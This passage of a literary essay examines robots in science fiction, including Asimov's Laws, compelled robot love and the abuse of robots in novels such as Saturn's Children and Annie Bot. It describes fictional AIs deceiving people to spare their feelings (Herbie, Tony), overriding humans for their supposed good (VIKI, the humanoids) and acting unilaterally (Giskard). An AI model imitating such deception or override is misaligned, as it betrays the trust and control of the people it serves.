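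To stop VIKI, a designer would also have to limit what a robot may do to one person for the sake of another. Asimov's First Law does not settle this, because it doesn't rank its ban on injuring people against its ban on letting them come to harm. If the ban on injury always came first, VIKI could not have people hurt to save humanity, the watchbirds could not kill the gunman, and the humanoids could not cut into Sledge's brain. But Robbie could not have snatched Gloria from the path of the tractor either, since he knocked the breath out of her. A workable rule would have to let a robot cause a small injury to prevent a large one, at least to the same person, so the robot would again have to weigh harms against each other.

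### What the guardians feel

Writers of these stories seldom consider what it is like to be the guardian. Sheckley says the watchbirds are not conscious and so have no sense of accomplishment or fear of failure, and his character Macintyre says they are no more conscious than a thermometer. Sheckley still describes a worn-out watchbird as responding "gallantly", which seems to be part of the joke. When the watchbirds conclude that they are alive, the engineers treat this only as a malfunction, and nobody asks whether switching one off might wrong it.

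The film gives one robot, Sonny, feelings and dreams, but he is also the only robot who can choose whether to follow the laws. After VIKI's defeat, the ordinary robots of his model return to their normal programming, and people put them into storage. Williamson was interested in the monster's side of a story, though not in this case. He told McCaffery that he had wanted to write *Rogue Star* (1969), his novel with Frederik Pohl, entirely from the viewpoint of a sympathetic monster, but that Pohl had insisted on including a human viewpoint.

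The humanoids could have been sympathetic characters too, because they are as unable to stop guarding Underhill as he is to make them leave. If they had brains like those of Asimov's robots, their duty to obey would conflict with their duty to protect him every time he told them to go away. R. Daneel Olivaw compared that kind of conflict to pain, so Underhill's complaints would cause them something like pain, and they would still have to stay with him.

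## If a robot cannot help loving someone, is it love?

Blaha (2019), in *The Robot Stories by Isaac Asimov*, observes that many of the conflicts in Asimov's stories arise because the robots interpret "harm" in increasingly sophisticated ways. Once a robot counts hurt feelings as harm, the First Law's injury clause forbids it to reject anyone who would mind, and the inaction clause requires it to comfort anyone who is lonely. Its makers have then given it compelled affection, meaning love or devotion that it has to feel or show.

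### Telling Susan Calvin what she wants to hear

In "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing fault has made the robot Herbie telepathic. While roboticists investigate the cause, he tells them what other people are thinking. Unlike an ordinary robot, Herbie always knows when the truth would hurt, so he lies, especially about romance. He tells Susan Calvin that a colleague is in love with her.

It isn't true, and she is deeply hurt when she finds out. When she makes Herbie see that his lies hurt people too, he can neither lie nor tell the truth, and he becomes catatonic. He knew through telepathy what people wanted to hear, but he seems to have given little weight to how they would feel when they found out he had lied.

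Herbie would have told Calvin that her colleague loved her whether or not it was true, so his answer was no evidence. Suppose she had thought there was a one in five chance that the man loved her. A yes from an honest mind-reader would have made her certain, but Herbie's yes should have left her estimate at one in five. Likewise, if a robot has to sound loving, nobody can learn from its words whether it loves.

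In "Satisfaction Guaranteed" (1951), a robot courts a woman. The manufacturer wants people to accept robots at home, so it places Tony, a household robot who looks human, with Claire Belmont, whose husband works for the company. She is reluctant to have him. Tony realises that she thinks very little of herself, and the First Law requires him to help. He redecorates her house and gives her a makeover. Finally he pretends to be her lover and makes sure the neighbours see him kissing her.

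Claire gains confidence, but she also falls in love with Tony and becomes depressed when the company takes him back to the laboratory. The company decides to redesign the model so that it will not seem to fall in love with women. Calvin objects that women may fall in love with robots anyway. Calvin is probably right, since a robot who listened patiently and improved the house might have won Claire over without kissing her. Unlike Herbie, Tony was back in the laboratory before he could see how unhappy he had made her.

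In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), Gladia Delmarre, who lives on the planet Aurora, has a sexual relationship with Jander Panell, a human-looking robot she has borrowed from his inventor, Han Fastolfe. She thinks of Jander as her husband. Somebody destroys his mind, and Elijah Baley comes from Earth to investigate.

Jander could hardly have refused Gladia. The Second Law would have made him obey if she gave an order, and if she only hoped, her disappointment might have counted as an injury under the First Law. His conduct therefore doesn't show whether he loved her. Unlike a human husband, he also couldn't keep their relationship secret by refusing to answer questions. Baley works out that Fastolfe's rival, Kelden Amadiro, learned of it by questioning Jander over a video link while Gladia was out.

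Giskard, the telepathic robot of *Robots and Empire*, shut Jander down to stop Amadiro from learning how to build robots like Jander. Like Herbie, Giskard could have foreseen the pain he would cause, in this case Gladia's grief. But Herbie broke down over hurt feelings, and Giskard kept working. He presumably weighed her grief against Amadiro's plan to reserve the galaxy for Aurora, which suggests that a robot can take feelings seriously and still decide to hurt them.

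### Devotion to one person

Tony acts the part of a lover, and Jander may have done the same. Other writers imagined robots who really feel affection. In some stories the affection comes from imprinting, an event that fixes a robot's devotion on one person. In others the robot can examine its affection and perhaps change it, or it comes to love someone although nobody designed it to.

*Supertoys Last All Summer Long* (Aldiss, 1967), by the English writer Brian Aldiss, is about David, a small boy who cannot please his mother. (The date comes from Aldiss's website, but the story probably first appeared in *Harper's Bazaar* in December 1969.) The world is so crowded that couples need the government's permission to have a child. David's mother, Monica Swinton, "had tried to love him", but they can't talk to each other. With help from Teddy, his talking toy bear, David starts dozens of letters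 to her in crayon but finishes none of them. In one, he begins to ask whether she loves him as much as something else, but stops before naming it.

Monica finds the letters and bursts into tears. Soon afterwards she learns that she and her husband Henry have won the parenthood lottery and may conceive a child. Aldiss waits until then to reveal that David is synthetic. Henry asks whether David is malfunctioning, and Monica replies that his "verbal communication center" is still giving trouble and that he may have to go back to the factory. Many human children can't put their love for their mothers into words, but Monica, who wept over David's failed attempts, now describes this difficulty as a defect.

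Aldiss never explains how David came to love his mother, though Teddy tells him why she has him: "Mummy's lonely. That's why she had you." While David struggles with his letter, Henry is at a company lunch, launching a synthetic servant that he promises will cure loneliness. Henry says the servant will always answer, and "the most vapid conversation cannot bore him". Henry's own wife already has a synthetic companion in David, and both of them are lonely.

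Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), which Stanley Kubrick had spent years developing from Aldiss's story, adds imprinting to the plot. David is now a prototype who looks eleven years old. His makers give him to Monica and Henry while their sick son, Martin, lies in suspended animation. Monica is uneasy with him but warms to him and activates his imprinting protocol, and from then on he loves her.

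Then Martin recovers and comes home. One of his friends pokes David with a knife, which sets off his self-protection programming. David grabs Martin, and both fall into a swimming pool. Henry wants the makers to destroy David, but Monica leaves him in a forest instead. David remembers the story of Pinocchio and sets out to find the Blue Fairy, hoping that if she makes him a real boy, his mother will love him. Trapped under the sea, he begs a fairground statue of the fairy to change him until his power runs out.

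David wants only Monica as his mother, but he would presumably have been just as devoted to anyone else who had activated the protocol. Before he reaches the statue, he meets Professor Hobby, who made him, and finds rows of copies of himself ready for shipping. Each copy will be able to love its buyer as David loves Monica. David travels with Gigolo Joe, a robot prostitute whose job, like Tony's, is to be attentive whether or not he feels anything.

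In Drew Hancock's film *Companion* (2025), an owner can still adjust a robot's devotion after it begins. Iris remembers how she met her boyfriend, Josh, but doesn't know that she is a robot he is renting. An app on his phone controls her emotions and her intelligence, which he keeps at 40 per cent. He has also removed the restriction that stopped her from harming people, so that she will kill a rich man for him. When she learns what she is, she runs away, before anyone has freed her from the app.

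Another robot, Patrick, has worked out what he is and loves his boyfriend, Eli, regardless. After Eli dies, Josh reprograms Patrick to be his own companion, and Patrick kills on his orders. Then Iris awakens Patrick's memories of Eli. Josh loses control of him, and Patrick, heartbroken, kills himself. If his love had been only a setting, it should have moved from Eli to Josh when Josh changed the setting. It came back with the memories, so what Patrick and Eli had lived through together must have been part of it. (An owner can also exploit such devotion, as in Charles Stross's *Saturn's Children* and Sierra Greer's *Annie Bot*.)

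### Robots who can examine their own devotion

People may have sympathetic reasons for wanting a lover who cannot help being kind. Swirsky's *Eros, Philia, Agape* (2010, first published in 2009) describes Adriana's marriage to a robot, Lucian. According to Writing Atlas, her father sexually abused her for years, and human intimacy terrifies her. She lives in his seaside mansion. When she sees how much her brother and his husband love each other, she decides she needs a partner too and buys one. In the story, she puts down a snapshot of her father at the shop and says, "Make it look nothing like him."

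Adriana needs somebody who will not hurt her, which is the safety a robot bound by the First Law would offer. But Lucian's mind is adaptable, and when she realises this, she becomes obsessed with finding out who he really is. Short SF Reviews' *Eros, Philia, Agape by Rachel Swirsky* (2023) describes how he develops his own personality and more free will. The couple have a daughter, Rose.

At the beginning of *Eros, Philia, Agape*, Lucian is packing to leave. He and Adriana now own their belongings jointly, and she bitterly tells him to take whatever he wants. He has given up speech. Rose follows him around the house, and as he holds her hand he wants to tell her that he loves her. Macmillan, the publisher, describes the story as a robot's quest to know love and himself "on his own terms".

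The title lists three Greek words for love, which roughly mean desire, friendship and selfless love. Lucian's departure answers one worry about compelled affection, because it shows Adriana that he was able to leave. It doesn't show that he never loved his family, since he still loves Rose as he leaves her. A human father who left a small child to find himself would get little sympathy. Lucian has a better excuse, because somebody ordered him as a husband before he had a self that could agree to it, but Rose still loses her father.

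Annalee Newitz's novel *Autonomous* (2017) is about Paladin, a new military robot who gets access to the programs behind her feelings. She owes the IPC, an organisation that hunts drug pirates, at least ten years' service to pay off the cost of making her. Her human partner, Eliasz, thinks she is male and is distressed by his attraction to her. *Degrees of Ownership* (Mandelo, 2017) explains that Paladin has no gender, but that her body contains a dead soldier's brain. When Eliasz learns that the soldier was a woman, he asks whether he can call Paladin "she". She agrees, and they begin a romantic and sexual relationship.

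Robots in the novel can become free by getting an "autonomy key". Splice Today's *Annalee Newitz's Autonomous is a Success* (2018) says the key releases a robot from human commands, and Fantasy Literature adds that it gives the robot access to its own programs. Paladin has programs for loyalty and attachment, which have been running in the background throughout her relationship with Eliasz. But Kirkus Reviews describes her feelings for him as "partially programmed, partially personally generated".

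Eliasz buys Paladin's contract and releases her from it so that she can decide for herself whether to stay with him, and she does. They quit the IPC and move to Mars, where people will make less trouble for a human-robot couple. Eliasz had relied on the soldier's brain to persuade himself that he loved a woman. By the time they move, an injury has damaged that brain, and Paladin can no longer recognise human facial expressions.

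Paladin's decision to stay is weaker evidence of love than it looks. If the attachment programs are still running, they would have led her to stay whatever else she felt, just as Herbie would have said yes whatever Calvin's colleague felt. Leaving would have shown that she could resist the programs, but she would have had to give up a partner she wanted to be with.

### Love that nobody designed

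In Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938), two young men, Dave and Phil, modify a household robot meant only for cooking and cleaning. She develops emotions despite this programming and falls in love with Dave. He avoids her for some time, then marries her and takes her to live on his farm. Over the years Phil helps her age her face to match her husband's. When Dave dies, she writes to Phil that she will drink acid to dissolve her metal parts, and asks him to bury her with Dave. In the last line Phil, the narrator, admits that he loved her too.

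Nobody ordered Helen's love, so it cannot be a product feature. Both men worked on her and came to love her, but she wanted only Dave. If a designer had simply made her devoted to her makers, she would have loved them both. Imprinting would explain her choice only if Dave had done something that Phil had not.

The SF Encyclopedia calls the story's sentimentality saccharine and describes Helen as "the ideal mechanical woman". Her feelings surprise Dave and Phil, but they suit Dave well. She keeps house, grows old at his pace and doesn't outlive him for long. Del Rey invented both her programming and her departure from it, and he made the departure turn her into a more devoted wife than anyone would have dared to program.

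Tanith Lee's *The Silver Metal Lover*, which the SF Encyclopedia dates to 1982, also involves a robot whose love goes beyond his design. The encyclopedia summarises its subject as the "awkward question" of whether you would let your daughter marry a robot. That is a parent's question, and it leaves out whether the robot wants to marry her. If he loves her against his design, she can tell her parents that nobody built him to flatter her, which Claire Belmont could not have said about her robot.

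This answer has limits, because a feeling can be unplanned without being freely chosen. Herbie's telepathy was also unplanned, and he could not switch it off. Helen's love may have come from an accident in her wiring. If so, she had no more say in it than David had in his, but no manufacturer gave it to her for its own gain.

### Does love have to be a choice?

One argument against calling compelled affection love is that we want people to love us for what we are like. David's devotion depended on who activated him, and he would have loved a crueller woman just as much. Tony would have courted any woman who thought as badly of herself as Claire did, so his attentions were no compliment to her. Another is that a lover must be able to withhold love. Henry Swinton's servant can't get bored, so anyone who took his attention as a sign that they were interesting would be mistaken.

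Both arguments set conditions that human love often fails to meet. A baby becomes attached to whoever looks after it, and would have become attached to somebody else in another family. Parents love a newborn before it has done anything to deserve it. Few people decide to fall in love, and many have tried to stop and failed. Ruling out David's love because he didn't choose it would also rule out much of the love in families.

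The humans in these stories may be no freer than the robots. The Kirkus reviewer finds Paladin's feelings believable but suspects that Eliasz, who is attracted to her so quickly, might have wanted any robot of her type. That would make his love less specific to her than hers is to him. He also grew up in a system of forced labour that punished him for his sexuality, and he did not choose how that shaped his desires.

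Actin, a minor robot in *Autonomous*, takes this reply furthest. As Splice Today recounts, he is a graduate student whose thesis adviser has mistreated him, and Paladin rescues him. Bug, a robot activist, offers to get him an autonomy key, but Actin wants to find a new adviser and finish his thesis. Bug demands to know whether this is what he wants or just his programming. Actin says the question has no answer, because he can't tell the two apart, and that he would still have a program after becoming autonomous.

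Actin is right that everyone has a program and nobody chooses free of all influence, but he concludes too quickly that it does not matter which program someone has. The plot of *Autonomous* concerns a drug that makes people more productive and gets them addicted. An addict might say that he loves his work and never chose his other passions either. The drug pirate Jack Chen still tries to find a cure, and few readers would tell her not to bother. They would think that the addict, unlike someone who had always loved his work, has a grievance against the company because it deliberately made the drug addictive.

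*The Robots of Dawn* includes a similar case. Santirix Gremionis, a clothing designer, keeps offering himself to Gladia after she has turned him down, which is taboo on Aurora. Under Baley's questioning, he realises that Fastolfe's daughter Vasilia arranged his infatuation. This helped Amadiro, who questioned Jander while Gladia was away from the house on long walks with Gremionis. Gremionis's feelings were no weaker because Vasilia had arranged them, and it would be odd to say he had never had them. But he now knows that they served someone else's plan, and he can ask himself whether he wants to keep courting Gladia.

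So the argument from choice would rule out human love too, but the comparison with human love overlooks the freedom people have after the feeling begins. A child attached to his parents grows up, makes friends and can eventually leave home without ceasing to love them. Someone who discovers that a lover has been lying can be furious and move out. Lucian has this kind of freedom and Paladin may have it, but David does not. He stays a child and keeps wanting Monica after she has abandoned him, for as long as his power lasts.

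David's feeling can still be love even though he cannot let go. Some parents go on loving a grown son who steals from them, and we still call that love. But Monica cannot judge from David's love how well she has treated him. His love after she leaves him in a forest shows only that the imprinting worked, whereas a human child's might be a sign of forgiveness.

These arguments all assume that the robot feels something. If Tony feels nothing, he did not return Claire's love, and it makes no difference whether he had a choice.

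### What does Monica owe David?

Early in *A.I.*, before Hobby's company builds David, one of Hobby's colleagues asks what responsibility a person would have towards a robot that genuinely loved them. One possible answer is none, because people do not usually owe someone anything just because that person is in love with them. Gladia, for example, owed Gremionis no more than a polite refusal.

Gladia did nothing to make Gremionis love her, however, while the film's Monica activated the imprinting herself. Monica is therefore more like a woman who adopts a child than a woman with an unwanted admirer. The Monica of Aldiss's story may owe less, since Aldiss does not say that she did anything to make David love her, but she did take him into her house because she was lonely.

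Neither Monica can owe David love if a duty has to be something a person can carry out. Aldiss's Monica has tried to love him and failed, and trying harder is unlikely to change that. Nobody can build love into her the way David's makers built it into him, so the manufacturer could never promise that she would love him back.

Monica could still look after David and tell him the truth. In Aldiss's story, David asks Teddy how to tell real things from things that are not real, and nobody has told him which he is. Teddy says they are both real, which comforts David for the moment but doesn't explain why his mother is so distant. In the film, Monica meets one obligation when she refuses to let the makers destroy David. But she breaks another by leaving him in the forest, because she knows he will go on wanting her and nobody else can take her place.

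Much of the responsibility for David belongs to his makers. Hobby's company placed David, a prototype that could not stop loving, with a couple whose own son might recover. When David finds his way back, Hobby treats the journey as proof that David can love and pursue a dream as a human being does. If Hobby believes this, he has a stronger reason than Monica to feel responsible, yet he has copies ready to ship to other families.

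Eliasz comes closest to meeting his obligations to his robot partner. He buys out Paladin's contract, which ends his legal power over her, and accepts that she may leave him, a risk Josh never takes with Iris. But Paladin still adapts to Eliasz. She goes on calling herself "she" for his sake, although she does not feel that she has a gender. Mandelo suspects that many nonbinary readers will recognise this habit of giving up one's own comfort for a partner's.

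David's love seems to be returned in the end, though by a copy of Monica rather than the woman who abandoned him. Two thousand years later, humanity has apparently died out, and advanced robots revive him. They recreate Monica for a single day from a lock of her hair that Teddy has kept. It is the happiest day of David's life, and as she falls asleep she tells him that she has always loved him. But she exists only because the robots wanted to give him what he longed for, so there is as much reason to doubt her love as his.

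## What happens to a robot that people may abuse and that cannot resist?

Nothing in the Three Laws protects robots from people. Suppose a man comes home angry and starts hitting his household robot with a chair. The First Law's injury clause stops the robot from hitting back. It may step out of the way, but it must stand still if he tells it to. Another robot in the room has no duty to help, since the inaction clause covers only human beings, and it must join in the beating if the man orders it to.

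Some people refrain from cruelty only because they fear the consequences. A dog may bite a man who beats it, and a servant may hit back, give notice or tell the neighbours. A robot under the Three Laws can do none of these things once its owner has forbidden them. Its safety depends on its owner's kindness, the cost of replacing it and the laws people pass. In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", Andrew Martin had no owner when two strangers ordered him to take himself apart, and he survived only because a human friend arrived in time.

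For Andrew this was one bad afternoon. Other writers have imagined robots whose whole lives consist of degradation, treatment that humiliates a being or uses it up as if its own interests did not count. (Robert Sheckley's "A Ticket to Tranai", Paolo Bacigalupi's *The Windup Girl* and the television series *Humans* and *Westworld* also deal with the mistreatment of beings made to serve.)

### Servants whose masters have died out

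In *Saturn's Children* (2008), the British writer Charles Stross imagines a solar system full of robots two hundred years after the last human died. Bernstein (2009), in a review with the same title, reads the novel as being about what the Three Laws mean to robots when there is nobody left to obey.

The narrator, Freya, belongs to a line of robots designed as lovers for humans, all copied from an original named Rhea. She woke up sixty-one years after humans went extinct and has never met one. The novel opens on the anniversary of the extinction of what she calls "my One True Love". She is sitting on a balcony high above the surface of Venus, drunk on battery acid and thinking about jumping.

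Kara.Reviews' *Review of Saturn's Children* attributes the robots' obedience to how humans raised them. Humans in the novel never managed to write an artificial mind from scratch, so they trained robots from models of human brains. This gave the robots human desires, but their makers also conditioned them over time to serve, as one might bring up a child. SelfAwarePatterns (2014) adds that humans wanted robots they could relate to, which gave the robots human weaknesses.

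In Asimov's later stories, a positronic brain cannot work without the laws, so a roboticist could defend them by saying that the robot could not have existed otherwise. Stross's roboticists could not say this, because they started from human brains, which work well without a duty to obey everyone, and added the obedience. That makes it much easier to see the obedience as something they did to somebody.

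They also seem to have left out the Third Law, the only one that might have benefited Freya. It would stop one of Asimov's robots from jumping off a balcony out of sadness. Freya tells herself that she isn't eleven any more and that she is free to choose to jump. A family tradition holds her back. Rhea resolved to live through all her deaths, and whenever one of the sisters dies, the survivors retrieve her memory chip and relive her death. Freya calls her reluctance to die a character flaw.

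### Companies that a robot must obey

Human law remained in force after humans died out, and some robots used it to gain control of others. In his Boing Boing review of the novel, Cory Doctorow explains that the makers had built some robots with empathy and others without it. Those without empathy set up shell companies to buy their own bodies from their dead and absent owners, so that each robot in effect owned itself. They became an aristocracy, the "aristos", who seized the deeds to other robots and fitted those robots with slave chips that forced them to obey.

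In *I Feel an Attack of Constitutional Law Coming on…*, the economist Brad DeLong (2009) infers that robots in the novel must obey "persons" and that the word includes companies. A robot may therefore ignore another robot's orders, but must obey a company that the other robot owns. DeLong compares this to the Fourteenth Amendment to the American constitution, which Congress passed after the Civil War to protect former slaves from their former masters. The courts then decided that companies were persons too and extended the amendment's protection to them.

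The comparison is close, but the amendment was at least meant to protect former slaves, while the Second Law never protected robots from anybody. The aristos' trick is more like that of Asimov's Solarians, who redefined "human" to narrow the class of beings a robot may not harm. The aristos widened the class of beings a robot must obey, and like the Solarians they did it without breaking a law or repairing a brain.

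DeLong's explanation can't be complete, though, because aristos would not need slave chips if every robot already had to obey every company. Perhaps the companies give the aristos legal title to other robots, and the chips make those robots work. The novel may not explain this, since DeLong quotes the novelist Ken MacLeod, who wanted more detail on how the ruling class rules.

Freya can at least disobey an aristo's personal wishes. In the first chapter, a bored aristo and her two small companions find her on a balcony and mistake her for a shirking "arbeiter", an indentured worker. She tells them, "I am a free woman." The aristo replies, "That can be fixed", and orders one of the companions, Stone, to deal with her. He attacks with a power mace. In the struggle his head comes off in Freya's hand, and it keeps threatening her until she throws his memory chip over the edge and flees.

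The Three Laws forbid none of this. They allow Stone to kill Freya for his mistress's amusement and Freya to pull off his head, because the moral code the robots inherited protects only humans, who are now extinct.

Freya's freedom is also expensive. Her line has a rule against leaving a sister in indenture, which has cost them a great deal, and she remarks that because they are free they are also poor. Slaves on Venus sleep in racks stacked six high, while she rents a room in an old freight container one deck above them. She now has to leave the planet, but the cheapest passage to the Moon would take her another six years to save for. She briefly considers indenturing herself to pay for it. Other robots do sell themselves when they can't make ends meet, so the aristos need not seize everyone they want. (Freya finds work as a courier instead, and the job turns into a spy plot.)

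### If a human came back

Several factions in the novel want to engineer a living human being. Doctorow says robots both yearn for this and dread it, because whoever succeeds might free all robots or enslave them for ever. Nobody has removed the robots' old obedience to humans, so a human could order every aristo to release every slave, or order everyone to serve the faction that raised him.

According to the reviewer at the blog Spontaneous Derivation, the Three Laws are very good for humans but would make slaves of these robots, who now live independently only because no human is nearby to give them orders.

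Freya would have more to lose than most. Ludlam (2009), in *Charles Stross, Saturn's Children*, notes that she could not resist any man who found her attractive, and calls the idea of such a robot disturbing in some ways. A slave chip would make Freya act against her wishes, and she would hate it. A man could take away her will without a chip, by giving her what she has wanted all her life.

MacLeod (2009), in *Thank God it's Friday*, contrasts Freya with the heroine of Robert Heinlein's novel *Friday* (1982), on which Stross drew. Friday is an artificial human whom hardly anyone accepts as human, so she needs to find a place where she belongs. MacLeod finds Freya's anguish "more intractable" because she loves a species that no longer exists. It would remain intractable if humans returned, because Freya would still follow the first man who wanted her, even if a judge like the one who freed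 Andrew declared her free.

Kara.Reviews' critic nearly lost patience with Freya because, for much of the book, other characters manipulate her and she only reacts. That is a fair complaint about a thriller, but her passivity also suits someone whose makers gave her a purpose that depends entirely on other people. She changes partly by wearing the memory chip of her more experienced sister Juliette, which makes her more like Juliette, and she takes charge in the last part of the book. Even so, humanity's extinction has only suspended her obedience to humans, not removed it.

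### An owner who can set his robot's desires

Annie, the heroine of Sierra Greer's novel *Annie Bot* (2024), lives with her owner, Doug Richards. According to Kirkus Reviews, her manufacturer, Stella-Handy, grows robot bodies from abandoned human embryos and gives them artificial brains. Buyers can choose a robot for cleaning, childcare or sex. Annie is a sex robot, which the company calls a "Cuddle Bunny". Richards bought her during his divorce, and she looks like his former wife with slightly lighter skin.

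Doug controls Annie's body and feelings directly. He can raise or lower her desire for sex with a spoken command, and can have technicians alter her weight or breast size (Woods, 2026, *Annie Botherations*). Annie also wants to please him. She can read his displeasure on a scale from one to ten, and she becomes anxious when it rises.

This scale works like a First Law that covers only the moods of Annie's owner, Doug. Herbie, who could read minds, at least cared about everyone's feelings. The scale also doesn't show whether Doug's annoyance is reasonable. He is a neat freak and resents Annie for not cleaning, though he bought a model that isn't designed to clean. A human girlfriend might tell him to clean up after himself, but Annie sees the number rise and starts cleaning obsessively to lower it.

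For most of *Annie Bot*, Annie insists that Doug is a wonderful owner. *Machine learning, robots, and abuse of power* (Robotics Through Science Fiction, 2024) attributes this to her programming, which leads her to see whatever he does in the best light. Horton (2025), in *Annie Bot, by Sierra Greer*, points out that readers can see the relationship is abusive even when Annie can't.

### A mind worth copying

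A year and a half before the story begins, Doug switched Annie to "autodidactic" mode, which lets her learn and act more independently. He did this because he wants more than a sex toy and would like his colleagues to take her for a real woman. In the film *Companion*, by contrast, Josh keeps his robot's intelligence at 40 per cent.

The robot Annie can learn to keep a secret as well as to be good company. Doug's best friend, Roland, comes to stay and presses her into having sex with him. He tells her to keep it from Doug, saying, "A secret will make you real." In a sort of exchange, he tells her how to learn to program robots. She is ashamed, but the secret also excites her.

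Over the following months Doug is sometimes affectionate and sometimes cruel. He punishes Annie by switching her off for weeks. He buys a cleaning robot, Delta, and has sex with her too, partly to hurt Annie. Stella-Handy discovers during Annie's maintenance visits that her brain has become unusual, and offers to pay Doug for copies of it. Doug takes credit for how she has turned out. Robotics Through Science Fiction observes that nobody asks Annie's permission, and that a company trying to make money has every reason to ignore signs that she is sentient.

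Annie's learning makes her more valuable to the company and more troublesome to Doug, and she gains nothing from either. An owner who wanted to sell an ordinary appliance would handle it more gently as its value rose, but Doug can sell copies of Annie and keep the original to punish. If the copies resemble her closely, they will also have learned how to live with a man like Doug.

Robotics Through Science Fiction suggests that Doug's pathological "training" of Annie may be what makes her truly sentient. The training may have hastened the change, but her learning mode explains it better, because she was already worrying about her secret and studying programming before his worst abuse. The distinction matters because attributing her sentience to the training would give some credit to Doug, who mistreated her.

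### The closet and the last command

When Doug works out what happened with Roland, Annie fears that he will erase her memory or discard her. She runs away, and to her surprise Delta wants to come too. They ask a Stella-Handy technician for help, but Doug has put a tracker in Annie and gets her back.

Doug orders Annie to raise her desire to ten and locks her in a closet for a week, where she can neither lower it nor satisfy it. Woods reads this as a form of rape, even though Doug never touches her. A man could lock a human partner in a closet, but he could not make her want him while she was there. Doug can, so he uses part of Annie's will against her instead of having to overcome it.

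Afterwards Doug says he is sorry. He sends Delta back to the company, agrees to a kind of couples therapy and seems to treat Annie better. Horton thinks Doug has changed but asks whether this makes the relationship any fairer. It doesn't, as long as Annie's comfort depends on Doug staying in a good mood, because he could reverse every improvement with a sentence.

Eventually Doug turns off the tracker and gives Annie a series of commands meant to let her decide everything for herself. He says he wants her to want him without being forced. She doesn't tell him what she thinks of this offer because she can't trust him, and she leaves. She isn't violent toward him, unlike the murderous robot in John Sladek's *Tik-Tok*.

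Woods gives Annie most of the credit for her escape, because her stubbornness led Doug to make the offer. That seems right but incomplete, since her freedom still came as an order from her owner. Delta wanted to leave as much as Annie did but never received such an order. If Doug had been a little more stubborn, Annie would presumably still be living with him.

Eliasz also released Paladin in *Autonomous*, but her decision to stay was hard to interpret. Annie's decision to leave is much clearer, because a robot designed to please Doug would not have left him unless the commands had worked. Woods is sure that Annie would have stayed if Doug had been kind from the start. In that case, neither Annie nor Doug could have told whether she stayed because she loved him or because she was built to.

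### A robot or a wife?

Sierra Greer's *Annie Bot* won the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize for the year's best science fiction novel, on 25 June 2025. Greer is a pen name of Caragh M. O'Brien, who had previously written for young adults (SF Encyclopedia, 2025). The Guardian's *‘Intense’ novel about robot abused by her boyfriend/owner wins Arthur C Clarke* (2025) says that Doug, who owns the robot Annie, treats her in a way "that would be abusive if she were human".

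Shortly before the award, Andrew M. Butler, who chaired the judges, made a similar point in *The Best Science Fiction Books of 2025* (Bishop, 2025). He said that if Annie were a real woman, people would call her treatment coercive control, but "if it's just a machine… well, it gets messy". The judges discussed the novel's ethics and their views of Doug at length.

Doug and the company may be able to persuade themselves that Annie is just a machine, but Greer tells the story entirely from Annie's point of view, so readers know that she feels anxious, guilty and angry. Little Miss had to argue in court that Andrew's wish for freedom was worth taking seriously, but Greer's readers don't need such an argument, because a being that feels all this can be wronged whatever its brain is made of.

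Many reviewers see Annie as a stand-in for women. Guleryuz (2025), in *In Sierra Greer’s ‘Annie Bot,’ patriarchy enters the chat*, argues that the novel is about women whom others treat like operating systems, and not really about robots. Runalong the Shelves' *Annie Bot by Sierra Greer* praises the novel as an accurate portrait of domestic violence, and Woods calls it a metaphor for unequal relationships between men and women. Bushwick (2025), in *A synthetic sisterhood*, traces Annie back to Galatea, the statue in Greek myth that comes to life for its sculptor.

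The comparison with women explains much of the novel's force, and probably why so many readers recognise Doug, but it can't account for everything he does. No husband can switch his wife off for weeks, sell copies of her mind or set her desire to ten, and those are among the worst things that happen to Annie. Horton's view is better. He thinks the novel works both as a picture of a bad relationship and as a serious treatment of what artificial minds might need and what rights they should have. It reminded him of "Eros, Philia, Agape", in which a robot husband also leaves. But he finds Doug less convincing than Annie, and thinks the plot is sometimes forced to fit the lesson.

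Another critic, in a review excerpted on Book Marks, sees the real love that the couple could have "if he were better and she were free". Doug works on improving himself for months before he does anything about freeing Annie, which might mean losing her.

### Is the abuse there to entertain?

A writer who condemns the abuse of a sex robot still has to describe the abuse, and some readers will enjoy the description, perhaps for the same reason that Doug enjoys owning Annie. On this view, the novelist sells the same pleasure as the manufacturer in the story, and adds disapproval so that readers feel comfortable enjoying it.

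The marketing of *Saturn's Children* gives the objection some support. Penguin Random House advertises the novel on its website with a line from a mixed *Publishers Weekly* review: "Sex oozes from every page". The review also found a deep message in the book about android slavery repeating humanity's past mistakes, but complained that Stross struggled to make it heard "over the moans and gunshots".

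Reviewers of *Annie Bot* also admit to some pleasure. Kirkus Reviews says the plot "titillates while sensitively exploring issues of consent". Scientific American's *A Sexbot Gains Sentience in an Eerie New Novel* calls the book unsettling but also compares it to "dish", or gossip. Both mean this as praise. They may well be right that a duller novel would have had fewer readers, but that defence applies to any book.

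Woods offers a better defence. He found the closet scene harrowing, but says that Greer doesn't dwell on the details and leaves no doubt that it is a violation. The scene also matters to the plot, because it destroys whatever chance Doug had of keeping Annie once she could choose. Most importantly, readers spend that week with Annie, not Doug, so they would have to ignore almost everything on the page to enjoy her helplessness as he does.

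*Saturn's Children* is harder to defend in this way. Freya is witty and looks forward to sex, so a reader can enjoy her much as her makers intended without noticing anything wrong. Doctorow says Stross was paying tribute to Heinlein's late novels, which were long, strange and full of sex, and such a tribute has to provide some of the same pleasures. MacLeod describes the book's society as both physically attractive and "ethically revolting". Stross does include a warning in the first chapter, where the aristos torment Freya because gambling has begun to bore them. Anyone who reads the novel only for thrills has something in common with them, though the fast pace makes this easy to miss.

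The objection is sometimes about readers' moral character rather than the robots, since fictional robots don't suffer. Philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant have argued that enjoying cruelty can make people crueller even when its target cannot be wronged. Reviews can't show whether these novels have that effect, because reviewers are not typical readers and seldom admit to enjoying scenes of abuse. Woods reports the opposite effect on himself. He thinks more men should read *Annie Bot*, and says he can still see a bit of himself in Doug.

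## What do robots do once the constraint is removed, loosened or chosen?

In "Little Lost Robot", Susan Calvin argues that robots resent people and only the First Law holds them back. If so, a robot that loses the law will turn on people as soon as it can get away with it. But a robot that never wanted to hurt anyone may carry on much as before.

A writer who frees a robot can have it harm people or leave them unharmed, so the outcome alone proves nothing. To make the outcome make sense, the writer must also decide what the robot wants, whom it likes and how people have treated it. The stories differ most in these decisions.

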